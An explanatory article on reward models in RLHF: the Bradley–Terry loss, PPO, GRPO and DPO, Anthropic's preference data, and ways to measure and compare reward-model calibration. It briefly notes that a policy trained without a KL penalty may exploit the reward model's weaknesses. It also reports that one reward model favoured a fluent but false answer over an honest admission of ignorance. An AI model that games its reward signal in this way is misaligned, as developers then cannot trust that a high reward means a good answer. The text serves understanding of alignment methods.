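# Calibration of reward models and its role in aligning language models to human preferences

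## How does a reward model turn human choices into a training signal?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model is calibrated when the preference probabilities implied by its scores match how often people choose each answer.

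RLHF comes late in a language model's training. The first and longest stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. A model with only this training continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), two models are given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which is only pretrained, produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with state governors, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training that included RLHF, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

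No formula measures whether an answer is good in this sense, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the standard recipe with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning, then reward-model training, then policy training. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one component among several, and Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

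### One prompt, two answers

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

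In the standard recipe, supervised fine-tuning comes before any such comparison. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the pretrained model trains on them with the same next-token objective used in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Developers then freeze one copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and continue training another, called the policy.

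Next the model writes several answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and people compare them. (The PRISM answers come from two different models, but the method is the same.) Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The training data record only which answer in a pair the person preferred, not by how much or why. For example, they do not show whether the problem with "Jacob Zuma" was the outdated name or the curt tone. People also disagree with one another, and the InstructGPT labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of what people in general prefer, so the reward model needs a rule that allows for noise.

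### From choices to scores

To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model, remove the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links these numbers to choices. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

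$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose that GPT-4's answer scores 2 and Flan-T5's scores 1. The score gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers GPT-4's answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95.

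Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss on the South African pair is 0.31, because the person chose the answer with the higher score. If the person had chosen "Jacob Zuma", the loss would be 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly the pair changes the scores. Its size equals one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice, so the slope is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order therefore change it most.

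The same loss explains why a score gap can represent a frequency. If 100 people judged the pair and 73 preferred GPT-4's answer, the average loss over those 100 choices would be lowest when the gap equals $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 73 choices but increase it by more on the other 27. Real preference datasets often hold just one judgement per pair, so a reward model can approach such frequencies only by pooling similar pairs, and how closely it does so has to be tested empirically.

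The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted preferences. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and an answer to a question about South Africa that scores 2 need not be as good as a poem that scores 2. Ouyang and colleagues set the constant by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

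Multiplying the scores, however, changes the predicted probability. Doubling them to 4 and 2 raises it from 0.73 to 0.88, and multiplying them by ten instead raises it above 0.9999. The order of the answers stays the same, so a test that counts only how often the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher would not detect this shift from a moderate preference to near certainty.

### From scores to a policy

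Once the reward model is ready, the human labels have done their work. The policy writes answers to new prompts, 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the reward model's scores take the place of human judgement. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, and it grows as the policy's output drifts away from that of the reference model. In practice developers often subtract the penalty from the reward for each answer. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write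 an answer that scores 2, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3, and the net reward is 1.7.

Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and its scores are reliable, if at all, only for answers like those it was trained on. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since a policy that maximized reward alone could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers set β to very different values. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes Anthropic's early assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used 0.001. With a KL divergence that typically stayed below 100, the penalty lowered the policy's reward by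 less than 0.1 points, and they suspected that they could have left it out.

Several algorithms pursue this objective or something close to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in 2022. In PPO, the policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it once it is complete. Another network, the value function, estimates the final reward at each token. The advantage, which is the reward minus this estimate, determines whether the update makes the answer's tokens more or less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clip on these updates. With a 20% clip, the objective gives no incentive to move a token's probability further in that round once it has moved by 20% in the direction the advantage favours. In RLHF, PPO needs both an explicit reward model and a value function.

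Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed, drops the value function, typically a network about the same size as the policy. Instead, it samples a group of answers to each prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and calculates each answer's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 would have advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. GRPO needs a score for every answer, but the score need not come from human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* trained its reward model on rule-based checks of correctness. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used a variant of GRPO on mathematics problems with correctness as the only reward, and omitted the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

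In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one, without any policy training. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers, using next-token loss. Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Both methods need an explicit reward model, but they use only the order of its scores if they pick one answer per prompt. Some implementations of rejection sampling instead keep the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, which relies on comparisons between prompts that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined.

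Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers exponentially. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it too expensive to compute. But the equation can also run backwards, from policy to reward:

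$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, just as any other constant does. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

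Training can then run directly on a fixed set of human choices, without sampling new answers. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of GPT-4's answer and halving that of "Jacob Zuma", relative to the reference model, gives an implicit score gap of 0.14 and an implied preference probability of 0.53. A policy trained with DPO therefore also predicts preferences, and one can compare its predictions with human choices in the same way as a reward model's.

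### Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data

Much of the research on reward models uses one dataset of human choices, which Bai and colleagues collected for their assistant. They call the reward model a "preference model". Crowdworkers held written conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the workers saw two replies, picked one, and then continued the conversation. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

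The crowdworkers compared replies in two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice, information or help with a piece of writing, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, also known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. In harmlessness training, the reply they picked therefore counts as the worse of the two.

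Anthropic collected the data in three tranches, according to the model that wrote the replies. The base tranche came from a model not yet trained with RLHF. The second tranche used the replies that an early reward model scored highest among several candidates, usually 16. The online tranche came from RLHF-trained policies that Anthropic updated roughly every week.

| Tranche | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
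|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | 22,000 | none |

Bai and colleagues largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told the workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The interface let people indicate how strong a preference was. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so these data contain no ties and few close calls. On a sample of the comparisons, Anthropic's own researchers made the same choice as the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. When Anthropic first reviewed its workers, roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data. A reward model that matches these choices perfectly is calibrated to that small group and the instructions they were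 given.

Helpfulness conversations tend to improve as they go on because each turn builds on the better reply, while red-teaming conversations get worse because each turn builds on the more harmful one. Anthropic chose this design so that crowdworkers could fully explore the model's failures, but Bai and colleagues came to believe that the design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

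## What does it mean for a reward model to be calibrated?

Take all the pairs of answers for which a reward model's scores imply an 80% chance that people prefer one particular answer. If the reward model is calibrated, people prefer that answer in 80% of those pairs. The same has to hold at 55%, at 95% and at every other probability. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, states the condition formally. With $\hat p$ for the probability that the Bradley–Terry model derives from the score gap, it is

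$$P\big(A \succ B \mid \hat p(A \succ B) = p\big) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

A single choice can't show whether a reward model is calibrated. The user chose GPT-4's answer to the South African question, a choice with a predicted probability of 0.73, but that choice would also be unsurprising if the right probability were 0.6 or 0.95. Measuring calibration requires grouping many predictions and counting the choices in each group.

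### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

For each pair of answers, the predicted winner is the one with the higher score. The reward model's confidence is the probability it gives to that answer, which is never below 0.5. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which people preferred the predicted winner.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes how to draw one. The predictions are sorted by confidence and divided into bins (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on), and each bin is plotted as one point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical. The points of a calibrated reward model lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

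The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. For $n$ pairs in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs. On 50 of them, the reward model has a confidence of 0.6, and people preferred its predicted winner in 29, or 58%. On the other 50, its confidence is 0.9, and people preferred its predicted winner in 35, or 70%. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.11, and nearly all of it comes from the pairs with a confidence of 0.9.

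Doubling every score leaves the accuracies at 58% and 70% but widens the score gaps. The gap behind a confidence of 0.6 grows from 0.41 to 0.81, which raises the confidence to 0.69. The gap behind a confidence of 0.9 grows from 2.20 to 4.39, which raises it to 0.99. The ECE rises to 0.20. Halving the original scores would instead lower the two confidences to 0.55 and 0.75, and the ECE to 0.04. Overall accuracy is 64% in all three cases.

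### The labelled-winner trap

The training loss uses the probability of the labelled winner, the answer that the dataset marks as preferred. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, explain why this probability does not work as the confidence in the ECE formula. The reward model ranks a pair correctly exactly when the labelled winner's probability is above 0.5, so for any reward model, every bin above 0.5 would have an accuracy of 100% and every bin below 0.5 an accuracy of zero.

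In the example, the 29 correct pairs at confidence 0.6 go into a bin at 0.6 with perfect accuracy, and the 21 incorrect ones go into a bin at 0.4 with zero accuracy. Both bins are off by 0.4. The pairs at 0.9 split into bins at 0.9 and 0.1, both off by 0.1. The overall error is 0.25, and it would be the same even if the reward model were perfectly calibrated, with accuracy of exactly 60% and 90%. Doubling the scores lowers this faulty error to 0.16, although the correct ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.20. The faulty error reaches zero only when the model is completely certain about every pair, so tuning a reward model to minimise it would make the model more overconfident.

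One remedy is to use the predicted winner's probability, as in the example above. Shen and colleagues prefer to enter each pair twice, once in each order, with outcome 1 when the labelled winner comes first and 0 when it comes second. They then bin the entries by the predicted probability that the first answer wins, and compare that probability with the share of entries in each bin whose outcome is 1. The pairs at confidence 0.6 become 50 entries at 0.6, of which 58% have outcome 1, and 50 entries at 0.4, of which 42% do. The ECE is still 0.11, but the diagram now covers the range from 0 to 1.

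Because this version of the diagram is symmetric about its centre, an overconfident reward model produces a line flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left half and below it on the right, as *RewardUQ* points out. An underconfident model produces an S-shaped curve.

Published work does not always make clear which probability it uses. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, define confidence as the logistic function of the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, which is the faulty version. Yet they report ECEs below 0.03 for reward models that are right on 64% to 72% of pairs. The faulty formula would give such low values only if the models were almost certain about every pair, so the calculation probably used the predicted winner. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026),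 which includes tests on control tasks, always lists the preferred item second, so every label is 1. The paper's reliability diagrams show only half of the probability range.

### What ECE misses, and what the Brier and log scores add

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With halved scores, the example reward model is slightly underconfident on some pairs (0.55 against 58%) and overconfident on others (0.75 against 70%). Two bins give an ECE of 0.04. A single bin for all 100 pairs would give 0.01, because the errors mostly cancel. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE because each contains few pairs. If people prefer the predicted winner 70% of the time, the observed share in a bin of ten pairs will differ from 0.70 by 0.11 on average, so even a perfectly calibrated reward model will seem to have a substantial error. ECEs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the bins and the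 size of the test set are similar.

A useless reward model can also have a low ECE. If a reward model gives every answer the same score, it predicts 0.5 for every pair. When each pair is entered in both orders, the first answer is preferred exactly half the time, so the ECE is zero. Shen and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they flipped 30% of the labels in a training set. Predictions moved towards 0.5, and the ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

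The Brier score and the log score avoid both problems, because they need no bins and they improve when a model is better at telling good answers from bad. Let $q$ be the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. The Brier score is the average of $(1-q)^2$ over all pairs, and the log score is the average of $-\ln q$. Lower is better for both. The log score is the Bradley–Terry training loss, calculated on test pairs. Using the probability of the chosen answer doesn't distort these scores, because each pair is scored separately and there are no bin averages.

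The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Roitman gives an example with a true probability of 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both score 0.25. The expected log score is 0.61 for the forecast of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. The log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily and has no upper limit. If the person chooses an answer to which the reward model gave a probability of 0.01, that pair adds 4.6 to the total log score, compared with 0.98 for the Brier score.

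The table applies all of these measures to the 100 pairs.

| Scores | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Faulty ECE (labelled winner) | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.55 and 0.75 | 64% | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.650 |
| Original | 0.60 and 0.90 | 64% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.723 |
| Doubled | 0.69 and 0.99 | 64% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.275 | 1.019 |
| All equal | 0.50 | 50% (guessing) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

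The reward model with equal scores has the lowest ECE of the four, but the one with halved scores has the best Brier score and log score. The model with the original scores picks the right answer more often than the one with equal scores, yet its log score is worse because the penalty for overconfidence at 0.9 outweighs the gain from its correct rankings.

The Brier score can be split to show this trade-off. When each pair counts in both orders and all the predictions in a bin are the same, it equals

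$$\underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-0.5\big)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; 0.25$$

For the original scores, the Brier score is 0.020 − 0.023 + 0.250, where the first term is miscalibration and the second is discrimination, or how well the reward model separates clear cases from close calls. Here miscalibration cancels most of the benefit of discrimination. Halving the scores reduces miscalibration to 0.002 and leaves discrimination unchanged. A Brier or log score alone does not show whether a poor result comes from miscalibration or weak discrimination, and both scores get worse on a test set full of close calls, so it makes sense to report them together with accuracy and ECE.

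### Calibration on average and on each kind of prompt

The definition of calibration groups pairs only by predicted probability, so errors on different kinds of prompt can cancel out even with perfect binning. Suppose a reward model gives its predicted winner a probability of 0.8 in each of 100 pairs of coding answers and 100 pairs of poems. People prefer the predicted winner in 95 of the coding pairs and 65 of the poem pairs. That is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the overall ECE is zero, even though the ECE is 0.15 for code and 0.15 for poems when measured separately.

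*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same point with weather forecasts. A forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain on some days in two seasons, and it rains on 20% of those days in the first season and 40% in the second. The forecasts are right on average, but too high for the first season and too low for the second.

The cancellation matters for RLHF because the policy learns from the scores on each prompt, not from an average. In the example, the reward model's score gap is 1.4 for both code and poems, but gaps that matched people's choices would be 2.9 for code and 0.6 for poems. The reward model therefore understates how strongly people prefer one piece of code to another, and overstates it for poems. No diagram that pools the two will show these errors.

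Researchers can check calibration separately by topic, language, answer length or group of labellers, but each split leaves fewer pairs per bin and makes the estimates noisier. The strictest standard would require the predicted probability that an answer is preferred to match the share of people who prefer it, for every pair. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues for this standard in text classification. Testing it requires many judgements of each pair, but most preference datasets have only one.

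### What is the true frequency?

If 70% of people would prefer answer A, then 0.7 is the right prediction for that pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, defines this probability as an average over the population of annotators. The average of $m$ labels from randomly chosen annotators is an unbiased estimate of it, with variance $p(1-p)/m$. At $p = 0.7$, the standard deviation is 0.46 with one label, 0.23 with four and 0.05 with a hundred.

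A single label gives almost no information about how often people prefer the predicted winner in that pair. Average calibration can still be measured by pooling the labels of many pairs with the same predicted probability into a bin, but the frequency in that bin is an average over pairs that may differ. If people prefer the predicted winner 70% of the time, the bin might contain only 70–30 splits, or it might contain some pairs on which everyone agrees and others on which people are evenly divided.

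Measured squared error overstates a reward model's true error even when each pair has several labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses three human-labelled datasets averaging 3.5, 4 and 7.6 annotators per pair. It proves that having few annotators adds a constant to the measured squared error, so even a perfect predictor has a positive error. For pairs with a true frequency of 0.7, the constant is 0.21 with one label and about 0.05 with four. The constant is the same for every reward model tested on the same data, so comparisons between models remain valid.

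A more serious problem arises when a dataset replaces several votes with a single majority label, a practice Halpern and colleagues describe as typical. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer answer A in every pair, and the reward model correctly predicts 0.6. The majority label is always A, so the model is 100% accurate at a confidence of 0.6, which gives an ECE of 0.4. The model seems badly underconfident because the labels omit the disagreement.

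Baan and colleagues measured this effect on a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 votes per item. A predictor that returned the vote shares had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority labels, while RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, had a better ECE of 0.14. Rescaling RoBERTa's outputs cut its ECE to 0.03 but reduced their average distance from the vote shares only from 0.26 to 0.22. The data contain no preferences between answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a reward model. Its ECE measures how well it predicts the majority's choice when computed against majority labels, and how well it predicts the share of people on each side when computed against individual labels. Anthropic removed the weakest preferences from its data, which probably has a similar but smaller effect.

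Even an exact frequency can have more than one cause. A 70–30 split may mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or that everyone leans towards A and picks it 70% of the time. In both cases, two people chosen at random disagree 42% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the way to tell the cases apart is to ask the same person twice. In the first case people always repeat their answer, and in the second they change it 42% of the time. A calibrated reward model predicts 0.7 for A in both cases, so its prediction shows how divided the choices are but not whether people hold lasting differences of opinion.

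### Other meanings of "calibration"

RLHF research also uses "calibration" for several other properties, and a reward model can have any of them without being calibrated in the sense defined here.

| Use of the word | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Calibration of an ensemble | The share of several reward models that rank A above B, and the share of people who prefer A |
| Calibration of bounds | The upper and lower limits of a predicted probability, and the observed frequency |
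| Calibration of rankings | Predicted and observed frequencies of whole rankings, or of the best answer among several |
| Percentile scores | An answer's score, and the scores of the reference model's own answers to the same prompt |
| Removal of a bias | Scores before and after a correction for something irrelevant, such as length |
| The policy's stated confidence | How sure the policy's answer claims to be, and how often such answers are correct |

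Halpern and colleagues call the ensemble property "pairwise calibration." Each reward model in the ensemble counts as one vote, however large its score gap, so doubling all the scores would not change the votes.

Thies and colleagues treat pairwise calibration as one of a family of calibration types. They show that a model can be calibrated on every pair and still be wrong about rankings of three items. In their example, all six orders are equally common, but the model gives a probability of one third to each of two opposite orders and one twelfth to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is still one half, which is correct. Good calibration on pairs therefore doesn't guarantee good probabilities for the whole set in best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks one answer out of many.

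Percentile scores and bias removal adjust a reward model's scores but don't necessarily calibrate them. A percentile of 90 means that an answer outscores 90% of the reference model's answers, not necessarily that 90% of people would prefer it to a typical one. Similarly, correcting for length may improve the ranking of answers but still leave every gap between their scores too wide.

A chatbot's stated confidence is about whether its answer is correct, not whether people prefer it. The chatbot is calibrated in this sense if, when it says it is 90% certain, it is right 90% of the time. It could give the user who asked about the South African president a well-calibrated statement of confidence even if the reward model used to train it was badly overconfident about which answer people like.

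## How well calibrated are reward models, and what throws them off?

A reward model can be close to calibrated when the test pairs resemble its training data. Bai and colleagues showed this in 2022 with Anthropic reward models of up to 52 billion parameters. To have enough test pairs, they held out 35% of the comparisons instead of their usual 5%, then plotted accuracy against the score gap. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

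This result gave Anthropic a reason to trust the scores as rewards. If a policy's replies score one point higher than another model's, crowdworkers should prefer them about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues limited this claim to replies that resemble the training data and have scores within the range tested.

Calibration was worse at high scores. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Even a calibrated reward model would show some of this fall, because two excellent replies tend to have similar scores and the model should be right on little more than half of such pairs. But the data also contained few excellent replies to learn from, and telling them apart may take more ability. Bai and colleagues warned that a higher reward therefore does not necessarily mean a better reply.

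On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was right 86% of the time but confidently wrong on three pairs. In each, it scored a polished but misleading reply above one that admitted ignorance. The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work, where it scored a fluent explanation far above a reply in which the assistant said it didn't know and suggested Google. The explanation wrongly said that the Electoral College has 270 members and that a candidate needs 250 votes to win.

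Bai and colleagues suspected that the reward model erred because it had trained only on replies from language models, whereas Anthropic's researchers had written the fluent reply. But the crowdworkers who labelled its training data might have chosen the fluent reply too, since Anthropic did not expect them to do much fact-checking. In that case, the reward model correctly predicted its labellers' mistaken preference.

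### Picking the best of four answers

Thies and colleagues carried out a broader test in 2026 with RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives four answers to each prompt, one of them correct. They evaluated the Bradley–Terry reward models on its public leaderboard. To turn four scores into probabilities, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two items. The probability that answer $i$ is the best of the four is

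$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. (The formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the exponentials, but the calculation presumably included them, since raw scores can be negative.) Thies and colleagues calculated the top-1 ECE by pooling the probabilities from all prompts, sorting them into ten bins, and comparing each bin's average with the share of its answers that were correct.

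Top-1 calibration belongs to a hierarchy that Thies and colleagues define for rankings:

| Type | What the model must predict correctly |
|---|---|
| Full-rank | The probability of every complete ordering |
| Sub-k | The probability of every ordering within each subset of k items |
| Top-k | The probability of each possible sequence in the first k places |

Sub-2 calibration is calibration on pairs. Full-rank calibration guarantees both sub-2 and top-1 calibration, but neither of those guarantees the other or full-rank calibration. A reward model with a good top-1 ECE may therefore still be poorly calibrated on pairs. In tests on film ratings and political preferences, a method that learned each pair separately was well calibrated on pairs, but a Plackett–Luce model fitted to the same pairwise predictions was not. Reducing the pairwise predictions to one score per item had distorted the probabilities,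 and a reward model is also limited to one score per answer.

On RewardBench 2, the best-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. The models' ranking by ECE most closely matched their ranking by overall benchmark score, though not perfectly. Some of this match is arithmetic, since if two reward models both have an average confidence of 0.9, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 70%, the less accurate one is more overconfident. Because the match is imperfect, a leaderboard based on accuracy alone can rank a poorly calibrated model above a better calibrated one.

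The agreement also varied by subject. It was strongest for safety and for "focus", which tests whether an answer addresses the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that this is because an answer can be more or less safe or relevant, so a reward model's confidence can rise gradually with quality, whereas one slip makes a mathematical solution wrong, however good the rest looks. They did not test this explanation.

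RewardBench 2 also records which answer is correct rather than how many people would choose it. As with majority labels, a reward model whose probabilities match the share of people who choose each answer can therefore look underconfident on the benchmark.

### How large are the errors?

Published ECEs range from about 0.03 to 0.27, but the tests differ greatly. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured 0.145 for an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, on summaries like those in its training data (*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*). Shen and colleagues measured 0.183 for a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from a language model. They tested it on the original RewardBench, which has two answers per prompt.

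*RewardUQ* used the same training and test data with newer models and reports ECEs below 0.1. It first screened out training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so its reward models are probably better calibrated than most. The effect of model size is unclear. The smaller of two models examined closely, with 0.6 billion parameters, made most of its predictions near 0.5 and was slightly overconfident in the more extreme ones. Yet gains on the paper's combined measure of accuracy and uncertainty shrank as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

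Two other papers train reward models to predict ratings on an ordered scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.267 for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter language model, 0.106 after ordinal training and 0.052 for a further refined version. These figures are for judging whether an answer is bad, normal or good, not which of two answers people prefer. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.028 on pairs, but it first fits a slope and an offset to half the test data and then measures the ECE on the other half.

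| Source | Test | ECE | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVine and colleagues | Summaries | 0.145 | One reward model |
| Shen and colleagues | RewardBench | 0.183 | Training labels from a language model |
| *RewardUQ* | RewardBench | Below 0.1 | Settings chosen for low ECE |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | RewardBench | 0.052 to 0.267 | Quality levels, not pairs |
| *WildReward* | RM-Bench | 0.028 | Scores rescaled on similar data |

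The lowest calibration errors come from reward models that were selected or adjusted for calibration. For an ordinary Bradley–Terry model without either step, the two direct measurements are 0.145 and 0.183, large enough to matter if a developer wants to read the scores as probabilities.

*InfAlign* (2024) states that reward models are "typically miscalibrated" in the percentile sense. For each of ten prompts, it compared the scores of 100 answers with their ranks, and found that the relationship was rarely linear and differed from prompt to prompt. This does not show whether the scores predict people's choices.

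### Score gaps without a limit

The training loss is one cause of overconfidence. If people disagree about a pair of answers and the dataset records all their choices, the loss is lowest at a finite score gap. But most datasets record only one choice per pair, and then the loss keeps falling, without reaching a minimum, as the gap grows in favor of the preferred answer. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

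Other pairs that resemble this one but have the opposite label can limit the gap between its scores. A large enough network may be able to distinguish all of these pairs and rank every training pair correctly, in which case the data are called separable. Each doubling of the scores then reduces the loss on every pair. On new pairs, the reward model might be right only 70% of the time, but with a typical gap of 5 its confidence would be about 99%.

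*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes this drift of the predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) likewise notes that the loss may have no minimum. Both papers add a term to the loss that keeps the reward gap that minimises it finite.

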